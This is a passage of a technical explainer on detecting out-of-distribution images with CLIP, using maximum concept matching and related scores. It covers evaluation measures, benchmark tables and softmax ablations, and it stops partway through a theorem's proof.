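# Maximum concept matching and its max-logit, energy and local variants: detecting out-of-distribution images with CLIP

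## Rejecting unfamiliar images with CLIP: the task and its measures

Maximum concept matching (MCM) is a method for deciding whether a picture shows any of the classes on a given list. It needs the class names and a frozen image-text model such as CLIP, but no training pictures of the classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed it as a safeguard for image classifiers, which otherwise label even pictures of things outside their list. Detecting such pictures is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, name autonomous driving and healthcare as fields where missing an OOD image could be catastrophic.

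The max-logit and energy scores start from the same comparison between an image and the class names as MCM, and differ only in the arithmetic that turns this comparison into one number. Another variant, GL-MCM, also compares patches of the image with the class names. The choice among them matters a good deal in practice. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on seventeen image datasets and found that the ranking reversed repeatedly from one dataset to another.

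### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

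Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the cosine of the angle between every image embedding and every text embedding. A cosine of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. Only N of the N² cosines compare an image with its own text. Training minimises a contrastive loss, which falls when these N cosines rise and when the other N² − N drop. The embedding of a dog picture thus moves towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other 32,767 captions in the batch. The loss is symmetric, penalising both errors in picking the right text for an image and errors in picking the right image for a text.

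CLIP uses the same matching to classify images. The user writes a class prompt for each of K classes, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds the prompts. CLIP computes the cosine similarity s_i between the image and each prompt i, and assigns the image to the class whose prompt has the highest similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on images of the task. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The wording of the prompt has some effect on accuracy. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes, which the text encoder cannot tell apart from the bare class name. Putting each name into the template "A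 photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%.

### A label for every image

One of the K cosines is always the highest, so CLIP picks a label even when none fits. Given a photograph of a tree and a list of only animal names, it picks an animal. Ming and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tree that CLIP labels a bird.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tree has a cosine of 0.21 with "bird", 0.19 with "dog" and 0.18 with "cat". Most software would report these as probabilities, and the conversion needs three terms that recur throughout the subject. The raw class scores of a classifier are its logits. The softmax turns K logits into K positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The temperature τ divides the similarities before this step:

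p_i = exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

Lowering τ magnifies the differences between classes. CLIP learns its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and limited it so that the cosines were never multiplied by more than 100, because training became unstable otherwise. At inference, CLIP multiplies cosines by about 100 (its native scale), which is equivalent to a τ of about 0.01.

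At the native scale the tree's logits are 21, 19 and 18, and the softmax gives "bird" 84%, "dog" 11% and "cat" 4%. At τ = 1 the same cosines give 33.9%, 33.2% and 32.9%. The 84% means only that "bird" has a higher cosine than the other two labels, by 0.02 over "dog", so it would be badly misleading to read it as confidence that the picture shows a bird.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the threshold

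The terms used in out-of-distribution detection come from models that learn a fixed set of classes from labelled examples. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for such detectors, describes the aim as finding test samples from a distribution other than the training distribution, and adds that for image classification this should mean the distribution of labels. The training labels and the list of classes are the same for an ordinary classifier, but they differ for CLIP because its pretraining data covers a huge range of subjects from the web.

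Ming and colleagues therefore define both terms by the user's list of classes. An in-distribution (ID) image shows one of the listed classes, and an OOD image shows none of them, whatever the pretraining data contained. CLIP's training pairs almost certainly included wolves, and CLIP might well recognize a wolf if "wolf" were among the prompts. But a wolf is still OOD for a user whose list has "dog" and not "wolf", and Ming and colleagues built one of their harder tests from pairs of classes like these. Adding "wolf" to the list would make the same photograph ID. Poor image quality does not make an image OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry dog as ID because its correct label is still on the list.

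A detector computes one score for each image, with higher values meaning more ID-like. MCM uses the largest softmax value over the class prompts. If the score is at or above a threshold λ, the detector accepts the image and assigns the label whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to it; otherwise it rejects the image. The usual way to set λ is to score a sample of ID images and choose the value that 95% of them meet or exceed. This requires no OOD images or labels, but it does require some ID images, so a "zero-shot" detector with a threshold set this way still uses some data from the task.

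### Measuring a detector: FPR95 and AUROC

Two figures dominate the literature, and ten invented scores are enough to compute both. Say that a detector gives five ID images and five OOD images these values:

- ID: 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40
- OOD: 0.65, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when λ is set to accept 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five ID images would reach only 80%, so λ has to drop to 0.40 to accept all five. The detector then also accepts the OOD images at 0.65 and 0.50, which are two of the five, so FPR95 is 40%.

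AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. The list contains 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The ID images at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 score above all five OOD images, which accounts for 15 pairs. The one at 0.60 scores above four, and the one at 0.40 scores above three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

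The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the weakest ID image scores 0.15 instead of 0.40, λ falls to 0.15 and four of the five OOD images pass. FPR95 doubles to 80%, while AUROC falls only to 80%, because the change reverses two ID-OOD pairs. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, so a modest difference in AUROC may accompany a large one in FPR95. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so two formulas that rank every image identically get identical results, even if their scores differ.

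The false positive rate also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Ming and colleagues treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. On the altered list, this rate is 40%, while the ID-positive rate is 80%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

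### Where the scores came from

The standard scores for this task were developed for ordinary classifiers. De la Jara and colleagues trace the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2017, the energy score to Liu and colleagues in 2020 and the max-logit score to Hendrycks and colleagues in 2022. All three are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained model without retraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that such scores assume by default a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for putting too little probability on the correct label from a fixed set. On a ResNet-50 of this kind with ImageNet as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 85.2% for MSP, 89.6% for max-logit and 89.5% for energy on the easier OOD sets, and about 76% for all three on the harder ones. CLIP is trained by comparing images with captions, without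 a fixed set of labels, so this ranking would not necessarily carry over to it.

The first detectors on CLIP gave the model names for the unknown classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) wrote prompts for the ID classes and the expected outliers, applied one softmax across all of them, and used the total probability on the ID names as the score. Their main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday classes, as ID data and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as OOD data. This is a near-OOD task, because the unknown classes resemble the known ones in meaning. It is also hard for people, and the researchers reached an AUROC of about 96% when they sorted the images themselves. CLIP reached 69.5% with the ID names alone and 94.7% with the outlier names added. On a far-OOD task with photographs of house numbers as outliers,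 adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

Such gains depend on knowing what the outliers will be. Esmaeilpour and colleagues objected that nobody knows this in practice, and built a detector, ZOC, that generates the extra names for each image. They trained a caption generator on top of CLIP's image encoder. For a new image, the generator proposes the 35 most likely words at every position of a caption, and these words are added to the known classes as candidate labels. The OOD score is the total softmax probability of the generated words. ZOC can detect an outlier even if the generator misses its exact name. In one of their examples, the image shows a boat, and the known classes are four animals, the airplane and the automobile. The generated words don't include "boat", but related words receive enough probability for ZOC to flag the image.

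Across five tests that split small-image datasets into known and unknown classes, ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0%. A baseline that took the largest softmax probability over the known names, the same formula as MCM apart from the temperature, averaged 87.3%. ZOC's advantage over trained detectors did not hold on every split. On CIFAR-100, a supervised method fine-tuned from CLIP's weights scored 83.5% against ZOC's 82.1%. ZOC also failed when an unknown class was closely related to a known one, as with tractors when "school bus" and "go-kart" were known classes. For every image, ZOC has to run a caption generator and embed a new set of words. MCM needs neither step because it uses only the known names.

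### The two main test suites

Most results for these scores use ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as the ID data, but the OOD images vary. The older suite combines images from four sources. De la Jara and colleagues trace it to Huang and Li in 2021, and Ming and colleagues adopted it for MCM. The newer suite, OpenOOD v1.5, has two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets.

| OOD set | What the images show | Older suite | OpenOOD v1.5 |
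|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Plant and animal species | yes | far |
| SUN | Scenes | yes | – |
| Places | Scenes | yes | – |
| Textures | Surface patterns | yes | far |
| OpenImage-O | Varied web photographs | – | far |
| SSB-hard | Classes from the larger ImageNet-21K | – | near |
| NINCO | Hand-picked objects outside ImageNet-1k | – | near |

SSB-hard, the larger of the near sets, has 49,000 images in 980 categories. Its classes lie outside ImageNet-1k but come from the same parent collection, so they are close in meaning to the ID classes. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its makers checked each image by hand to make sure it contained nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) reports that earlier datasets were contaminated in this way. Both suites remain in use, though De la Jara and colleagues chose OpenOOD v1.5 because it separates near from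 far sets and because the older collection has known flaws.

Fort and colleagues use "near" and "far" to describe how close an OOD set is in meaning to the in-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues found that criterion too ambiguous for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes already cover such a wide range of subjects, and instead grouped the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Their main ImageNet results come from conventional classifiers, so a set labelled "far" may not be easy for CLIP. They also average AUROC over the datasets within each group, which gives NINCO's 5,879 images the same weight as SSB-hard's 49,000.

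## How the maximum concept matching score is computed and what it first achieved

Ming and colleagues treat the text embedding of each class prompt as a prototype, or "concept", of that class. MCM measures how clearly an image matches the closest concept. The calculation adds little more than a softmax and a threshold to ordinary zero-shot classification with CLIP.

### The procedure

The user prepares the list of classes once:

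1. Write a prompt for each of the K class names. Ming and colleagues used "this is a photo of a" followed by the name.
2. Pass each prompt through the text encoder and divide the resulting embedding by its length, so that all K vectors have length 1. In CLIP-B/16, the model behind most of the original experiments, each vector has 512 numbers.

The remaining steps apply to each new image:

3. Pass the image through the image encoder and divide its embedding by its length.
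4. Take the dot product of the image embedding with each of the K prompt embeddings. Because all the vectors have length 1, these dot products are the cosine similarities s_1 to s_K.
5. Divide the cosines by the temperature τ, apply the softmax and keep the largest value:

S_MCM = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

6. Compare the score with the threshold λ. If the score is at least λ, accept the image and return the class with the highest cosine. Otherwise, reject the image as OOD.

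Ming and colleagues set τ to 1 by default, so the division in step 5 changes nothing. The photograph of a tree from the earlier example had cosines of 0.21, 0.19 and 0.18 with the names "bird", "dog" and "cat", which gives an MCM score of 0.339. A photograph of a dog with cosines of 0.19, 0.29 and 0.21 with the same names would score 0.354. With λ at 0.345, the detector labels the dog photograph "dog" and rejects the tree.

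The softmax doesn't change the order of the classes, so an accepted image gets the same label CLIP would give it without MCM. That label can still be wrong, because MCM doesn't correct CLIP's classification errors. CLIP-B/16 classified 67.0% of the ImageNet-1k images correctly in these experiments.

The user needs only the class names and, to set λ, some unlabeled ID images. Switching to a new list of classes requires only embedding the new names and choosing a new λ. Scoring an image takes little compute, since it requires one pass through the image encoder and K dot products.

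The published FPR95 figures make choosing λ look slightly easier than it is. Researchers usually set λ on the ID test images themselves, as De la Jara and colleagues note, but a user has to set it on other images. De la Jara and colleagues reserved 1,000 unlabelled training images per task for this. With that many images, λ depends on roughly the 50 lowest scores, and the detector will usually accept between about 93.6% and 96.4% of new ID images from the same distribution. With only 100 images, the range widens to roughly 90% to 98%.

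### Why the scores lie just above 1/K

An MCM score of 0.354 for a clear photograph of a dog may look suspiciously low. The reason becomes clear after dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of the highest cosine, s_max:

S_MCM = 1 / [1 + Σ exp((s_j − s_max)/τ)]

The sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. If all the cosines are equal, every term is 1 and the score is 1/K, its lowest possible value. The score can approach 1 only if every term is close to 0. At τ = 1, this would require the highest cosine to exceed the others by several units, but cosines can't differ by more than 2. Ming and colleagues found that CLIP's cosines between images and prompts nearly always lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Within that range, the differences are at most 0.2, so at τ = 1 each term is at least exp(−0.2), or about 0.819.

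For a list of 100 classes, this limits the score to between 0.0100 and 0.0122, and Ming and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.011. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, the range is 0.00100 to 0.00122, so every score would be 0.001 when rounded to three decimal places. Even an impossibly good match, with a cosine of 1 for one class and −1 for all the others, would score only 0.007.

The score is therefore not the probability that an image is ID. The softmax divides a total of 1 among the listed classes, with no share for "none of these", and the size of the score depends mostly on the number of classes. A threshold chosen for one list will not work for a list of a different length. At λ = 0.011, a detector with ten classes would accept every image, because no score can fall below 0.1, and one with the 1,000 ImageNet classes would reject every image. The narrow range of the scores does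 not affect FPR95 or AUROC, which depend only on their order.

### Results on eight lists of classes

Ming and colleagues tested MCM on eight ID datasets, using the same CLIP-B/16 model for all of them. Four each cover a single subject: car models (Stanford-Cars), cat and dog breeds (Oxford-Pet), dishes (Food-101) and bird species (CUB-200). The other four are ImageNet-1k and subsets of it with 10, 20 and 100 classes. The OOD images came from the older suite of four sources. Its iNaturalist portion contains 110 classes of plants, and its SUN and Places portions contain 50 categories each.

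| ID dataset | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 99.89 |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 99.78 |
| Oxford-Pet | 2.85 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 99.62 |
| Food-101 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.86 | 4.04 | 1.86 | 99.43 |
| ImageNet-20 | 1.02 | 2.55 | 4.40 | 2.43 | 2.60 | 99.32 |
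| CUB-200 | 9.83 | 4.93 | 6.65 | 6.97 | 7.09 | 98.66 |
| ImageNet-100 | 18.13 | 36.45 | 34.52 | 41.22 | 32.58 | 94.48 |
| ImageNet-1k | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 | 90.77 |

With car models as the ID classes, MCM wrongly accepted fewer than one OOD image in a thousand, using no training images from the task. This is impressive, although the OOD images showed plants, landscapes and surface patterns, which are easy to tell from cars. The highest raw cosine similarity, without softmax, did about as well on this dataset.

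MCM did much worse on ImageNet-1k. Its AUROC was above 90%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of the ID images, it accepted 42.74% of the OOD images. Across the four ImageNet datasets, this error rate rose with the number of classes, starting from 0.33%. But the number of classes can't be the only cause, because CUB-200 has twice as many as ImageNet-100 and a far lower FPR95. CUB-200 contains only birds, while the randomly sampled classes of ImageNet-100 cover many kinds of objects, some of which may well appear in, or resemble, the scenes and textures in the OOD sets.

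Ming and colleagues also tried simpler ways of comparing the cosines on ImageNet-1k. A score based only on the gap between the highest and second-highest cosines had an average FPR95 of 89.19%, more than twice that of MCM. ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as dog breeds, so the two highest cosines are probably close for many ID images too. MCM partly avoids this problem by comparing the highest cosine with all the others.

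De la Jara and colleagues obtained 42.7% on the same ImageNet-1k test with their own implementation, so the figure is reproducible. They also found one photograph in both Places and the ImageNet validation set, with differences due only to file encoding, so the test counts the same picture as both OOD and ID. They did not estimate how common such duplicates are.

### Comparison with trained detectors

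The 2022 paper compared MCM with several detectors trained on labelled ImageNet-1k images. Two of them used a linear probe, a single trained layer that turns CLIP's frozen image embedding into one logit per class. The first scored images by maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the second by the energy score. Two other detectors did not use CLIP. One was a fully fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT-B), following Fort and colleagues, and the other was MOS, a method by Huang and Li that requires some fine-tuning and builds on a network called BiT.

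| Detector | Training on ImageNet-1k | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, CLIP-B/16 | none | 42.74 | 90.77 | 67.01 |
| Energy, CLIP-B/16 | linear probe | 35.92 | 92.26 | 79.39 |
| MSP, CLIP-B/16 | linear probe | 59.89 | 82.04 | 79.39 |
| Fort and colleagues, ViT-B | full fine-tuning | 45.12 | 88.25 | 81.25 |
| MOS, BiT | fine-tuning | 39.97 | 90.11 | 75.16 |

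MCM outperformed MSP and the fine-tuned vision transformer, and MOS on AUROC only. But the energy score on a linear probe beat MCM on both measures, and the probe also classified the ID images more accurately. The larger CLIP-L/14 model did not change this order. Ming and colleagues' claim that MCM outperforms methods that require training therefore holds for only some of those methods. A user who has labelled ImageNet images and can train one layer would have done better with the probe and the energy score.

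The two linear-probe detectors used the same trained layer, so the 24-point drop in FPR95 from MSP to energy came only from the change of score. MSP takes the largest softmax value, as MCM does, but it uses logits from a layer trained with cross-entropy, while MCM uses cosine similarities with class prompts. MSP's poor result shows that how well this formula works depends on the kind of logits it is applied to.

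Labelled images are scarcer for narrow tasks. Stanford-Cars has about 40 training images per class and CUB-200 about 30, which makes fine-tuning difficult. Fine-tuning did not always improve detection, even where it raised accuracy. On Food-101, it raised accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5%, but MSP on the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 99.5%, about the same as MCM's 99.4%.

Ming and colleagues also compared MCM with a detector modelled on ZOC, the method of Esmaeilpour and colleagues that generates extra class names for each image. They used a stronger caption generator and removed generated names that matched an ID class, since a caption for an ID picture often contains the correct class. If the generator produces "bird" and "tree" for a bird in a tree, and "bird" is already on the list, the duplicate takes about half of the probability and makes the picture look OOD. The caption-based detector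 still did worse than MCM on all four OOD sets when ImageNet-20 supplied the ID classes. MCM's own developers did the reimplementation, but the result supports their point that badly chosen extra names can hurt detection.

### Class prototypes from text or from pictures

MCM represents each class by a sentence. An older alternative, the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, represents it by the average embedding of training pictures. The score measures how far a new image lies from the nearest class average, and it gives less weight to directions in which the ID images themselves vary a lot. If z is the image embedding, μ_c the average for class c and Σ the covariance matrix shared by the classes, the score is

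S_Maha = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Ming and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score with CLIP-B/16's image encoder, so it differed from MCM mainly in using images instead of text. With ImageNet-1k as the ID data, it averaged an AUROC of 73.14%, compared with 90.77% for MCM. It also needs enough images to estimate the covariance matrix, which is harder with many classes and few examples of each.

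A simpler experiment by De la Jara and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used CLIP-B/16 image embeddings to compare images from the four older OOD sets with a gallery of 25,000 ImageNet photographs, and scored each image by its highest cosine similarity to any photograph in the gallery. A threshold that accepted 95% of other ImageNet photographs also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images. De la Jara and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the OOD sets. It also suggests that closeness to some ID picture is a poor test of membership when the ID classes are as varied as ImageNet's.

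### Two harder tests

The next test used OOD classes that are close in meaning to the ID classes. Ming and colleagues built ImageNet-10 to resemble CIFAR-10, with classes such as warplane, Siamese cat, Swiss mountain dog, horse and container ship. They chose the 20 classes of ImageNet-20 by their distance from the ImageNet-10 classes in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. ImageNet-20 includes the timber wolf, zebra, sailboat and space shuttle, as well as less obviously related classes such as the starfish.

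With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, MCM had an FPR95 of 5.00%, compared with 9.38% for MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP and 78.32% for Mahalanobis. With the roles reversed, MCM had 12.91%, slightly worse than the fine-tuned MSP at 12.51% but far better than Mahalanobis at 43.03%. The related classes were clearly harder for MCM than the four far OOD sets, where its average FPR95 with ImageNet-10 as ID was only 0.33%. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) later improved on MCM's 5.00%, reporting an FPR95 of 3.84% with a method that uses a multimodal large language model.

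The 5.00% came from an easy test with ten well-separated classes, so it doesn't show that MCM can generally handle near-OOD images. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID, De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 79.9% for MCM on NINCO and 88.7% on SSB-hard, the two near-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5. At those rates, MCM accepts most of the images it should reject. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation set, reports an FPR95 of 87.0% for the best of seven zero-shot scores on CLIP-B/16.

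The other hard test used misleading backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset places bird photographs from CUB-200 on backgrounds of water or land, and the type of bird is correlated with the background. A model trained on these pictures can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The OOD images have the same kinds of background but no bird. One might show a boat on water. Earlier detectors based on ResNet image classifiers had done badly on these images.

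Mahalanobis was the best detector, with an FPR95 of 2.21% against 5.87% for MCM. MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP reached 39.57%, which Ming and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning on images with the misleading correlation. Mahalanobis and MCM both used CLIP's pretrained embeddings, so the result supports those embeddings more than it supports text prototypes. It also limits what can be concluded from the ImageNet comparison, because image-based prototypes failed on ImageNet's long and varied list of classes but worked very well when birds were the only ID subject.

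### Prompt ensembling and later methods

A single prompt may describe a class poorly, so Ming and colleagues tried combining several. They put each class name into five templates and averaged the resulting embeddings. The templates were "A photo of a", "A blurry photo of a", "A photo of many", "A photo of the large" and "A photo of the small", each followed by the class name. On ImageNet-1k with the larger CLIP-L/14 model, this lowered the average FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23%. The user can compute the averages in advance, so the method adds no computation per image.

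Ensembling also raised classification accuracy by about 2% on CLIP-B and 3% on CLIP-L. But the 80 templates that Radford and colleagues had written for ImageNet gave slightly worse OOD detection results than the five.

Newer detectors have beaten all these ImageNet-1k figures. NegLabel also compares each image with words unrelated to the ID classes, as Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, measured 26.0% for NegLabel on the older suite. They also report 18.86% for a detector that learns which layers of CLIP to use for each image, but this detector needs some ID images and pictures from the web for training.

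## Softmax against raw cosine: the first experiments and the theorem

Ming and colleagues tested what the softmax contributes to MCM by removing it and scoring each image with its highest raw cosine. They kept the CLIP-B/16 model and the four OOD sets of the older suite, and compared the results with MCM at τ = 1.

| ID dataset | FPR95 with softmax (%) | FPR95 without (%) | AUROC with softmax (%) | AUROC without (%) |
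|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74 | 69.08 | 90.77 | 83.59 |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60 | 13.93 | 99.32 | 97.71 |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 99.78 | 99.46 |
| Food-101 | 1.86 | 2.37 | 99.43 | 99.28 |
| Stanford-Cars | 0.08 | 0.07 | 99.89 | 99.98 |
| Oxford-Pet | 1.70 | 0.14 | 99.62 | 99.95 |

On ImageNet-1k, the raw cosine did much worse than MCM on all four OOD sets. It accepted 86.61% of the Textures images, compared with 57.77% for MCM. Both scores did better on the shorter ImageNet lists, but the raw cosine's error rate was still more than five times MCM's on ImageNet-20 and almost seven times MCM's on ImageNet-10.

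On the lists with a single subject, the softmax brought little or no benefit. On cat and dog breeds, MCM accepted about twelve times as many OOD images as the raw cosine did. On Food-101, MCM's average was slightly better, but only because of Textures, where its FPR95 was 4.04% and the raw cosine's was 8.33%. The raw cosine was better on the other three sets. On SUN, for example, its FPR95 was 0.09%, compared with 0.90% for MCM.

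Ming and colleagues call the results on these three lists similar, which is fair in absolute terms because the largest difference is about 1.6 points. But their conclusion that CLIP needs softmax scaling for OOD detection is based on the ImageNet lists. They did not report a raw-cosine result for CUB-200, their fourth single-subject list. De la Jara and colleagues later tested the CUB-200 bird species under a different protocol and measured an FPR95 of 23% for MCM and 2% for max-logit, which ranks images exactly as raw cosine does.

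A plausible reason for this split is that a landscape has a low cosine with every car model or dog breed, so a threshold on the raw value is enough to reject it. This is less likely to work with a more varied list of classes. The number of classes can't explain the split, because Food-101 has ten times as many as ImageNet-10 and gained far less from the softmax.

### A second ablation that changes two things

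Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also removed the softmax from a CLIP-based score. Their score extends MCM with neutral prompts, sentences that name no particular object. It includes as many neutral prompts as classes in the softmax denominator, so an image that matches the neutral prompts gets a lower score. On ImageNet-1k with the same four OOD sources, the average FPR95 was 32.79% with the softmax and 63.75% without it.

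The softmax accounts for only part of those 31 points. Removing it also removes the influence of the neutral prompts, as the researchers note, because the score is then the highest cosine with a class name. MCM, which has the softmax but no neutral prompts, reached 42.82% in the same comparison. The neutral prompts may therefore account for about ten of the 31 points, though MCM also used different wording for the classes.

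The 2024 result without softmax can be compared directly with the 69.08% from 2022, because both use the highest raw cosine on CLIP-B/16. But the 2024 experiment used bare class names instead of full prompts. The bare names did much better on Places (46.31% against 63.67%) and worse on iNaturalist (70.27% against 61.66%). If the wording caused these differences, the raw cosine is quite sensitive to it. Both experiments found that the raw cosine does badly on ImageNet-1k.

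### The explanation from nearly equal cosines

Ming and colleagues attribute the softmax's advantage to the pattern of an image's cosines across all the classes. They observed that an OOD image has nearly the same cosine with every class, while an ID image tends to have one that stands out. But the highest cosines of ID and OOD images overlap, especially on long class lists, where some ID images match even their own class weakly.

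Suppose an ID image has a cosine of 0.25 with its own class and 0.15 with each of three others, while an OOD image has a cosine of 0.26 with one class and 0.24 with each of the other three (these numbers are invented). Ranking by maximum cosine puts the OOD image higher. At τ = 1, MCM gives the ID image 0.269 and the OOD image 0.254, which is the right order, because the softmax depends only on the differences between cosines.

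*Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) supports the claim that raw cosines overlap. It compared the cosines of images with correct and incorrect class descriptions and found a large overlap between the two distributions, so a wrong description of one image can have a higher cosine than the correct description of another. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest cosine is larger for ID images on average. The raw cosine therefore carries some information even on ImageNet-1k, where its AUROC of 83.59% is far above chance.

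It is less clear why the cosines of an OOD image should be nearly equal. Ming and colleagues point to contrastive training at a low temperature, which tends to spread embeddings evenly over a sphere. In hundreds of dimensions, evenly spread points are almost equally far from one another. In 512 dimensions, the cosines between them would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.044.

This accounts for the narrow spread, but CLIP's cosines between images and texts do not centre on 0. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* reports an average of 0.20, so the embeddings can't be evenly spread. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) instead describes embeddings that lie around a point away from the origin. An embedding close to the average then has a fairly high cosine with most others. The paper argues that this helps CLIP cope with training batches in which one caption fits several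 images. In this geometry, an OOD image could still have nearly equal cosines with all classes, but those cosines would be well above 0.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the near-equality to how CLIP is trained. Early training mostly pulls images towards their own captions. Once these pairs are close, the loss mainly pushes images away from the wrong captions they resemble most, which spreads the embeddings out. The paper links this to overly uniform predictions for inputs that match no text strongly. It supports the explanation of Ming and colleagues, although it is about estimating a model's accuracy, not detecting OOD images.

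### Why classifiers trained with cross-entropy may behave differently

Ming and colleagues expect the softmax to make OOD detection worse for an ordinary classifier. Cross-entropy training heavily penalises nearly equal logits, so the logit of the correct class is far above the others even before the softmax. The softmax can then push the scores of both ID and OOD images towards 1.

For example, suppose an ID image has logits of 14, 9 and 8, and an OOD image has logits of 8, 2 and 1. The largest logit ranks the ID image higher, but the maximum softmax probability is 0.991 for the ID image and 0.997 for the OOD image. Softmax ranks the ID image lower because its two largest logits are closer together. This fits the linear-probe results on CLIP, where the energy score did far better than MSP.

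The rule doesn't hold for all such classifiers. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Replacing the softmax score with the largest logit made detection worse for most of them, though some vision transformers improved greatly.

The contrast with CLIP is also partly due to scale. CLIP's contrastive loss is itself a cross-entropy over the captions in a batch, computed on the scaled-up cosines. A difference of 0.05 between two cosines looks small at τ = 1, but becomes a difference of 5 between logits at CLIP's native scale.

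### The assumption and the theorem

Ming and colleagues turned their explanation into a theorem about false positive rates. Let s_max be the highest cosine of an image and s_2 the second-highest, whichever classes they belong to. Assumption 3.1 of their paper requires a positive number δ such that, for every OOD image (strictly, with probability 1),

[1/(K − 1)] Σ (s_2 − s_i) < δ

The sum runs over all classes except the best match. If δ is small, the cosines with these K − 1 classes are nearly equal on average. The assumption does not limit s_max, so an OOD image can still match one class much better than the rest.

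The theorem compares two detectors. One accepts an image if its highest raw cosine reaches a threshold λ_wo ("wo" stands for "without softmax"). The other is MCM with temperature τ and threshold λ. Theorem 3.1 states that if the assumption holds and τ is greater than

T = λ(K − 1)(λ_wo + δ − s_2) / (Kλ − 1)

then the false positive rate of MCM is no higher than that of the raw cosine:

FPR(τ, λ) ≤ FPR_wo(λ_wo)

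The assumption adds little by itself because cosines are bounded, so some δ always satisfies it. The theorem is useful only if δ is small, since a larger δ raises T and makes the condition τ > T harder to meet.

### How the proof works

The proof establishes more than a comparison of two rates. If τ exceeds T, every OOD image that MCM accepts is one that the raw cosine accepts as well. It takes four steps:

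1. Suppose that MCM accepts an OOD image because its score exceeds λ. Inverting the score gives

   Σ exp((s_i − s_max)/τ) < 1/λ

   where the sum runs over all K classes.

2. For any number x, e^x is at least 1 + x. Replacing each exponential with this smaller value leaves the left side below 1/λ, and rearranging gives

   Σ (s_max − s_i) > τ(K − 1/λ)

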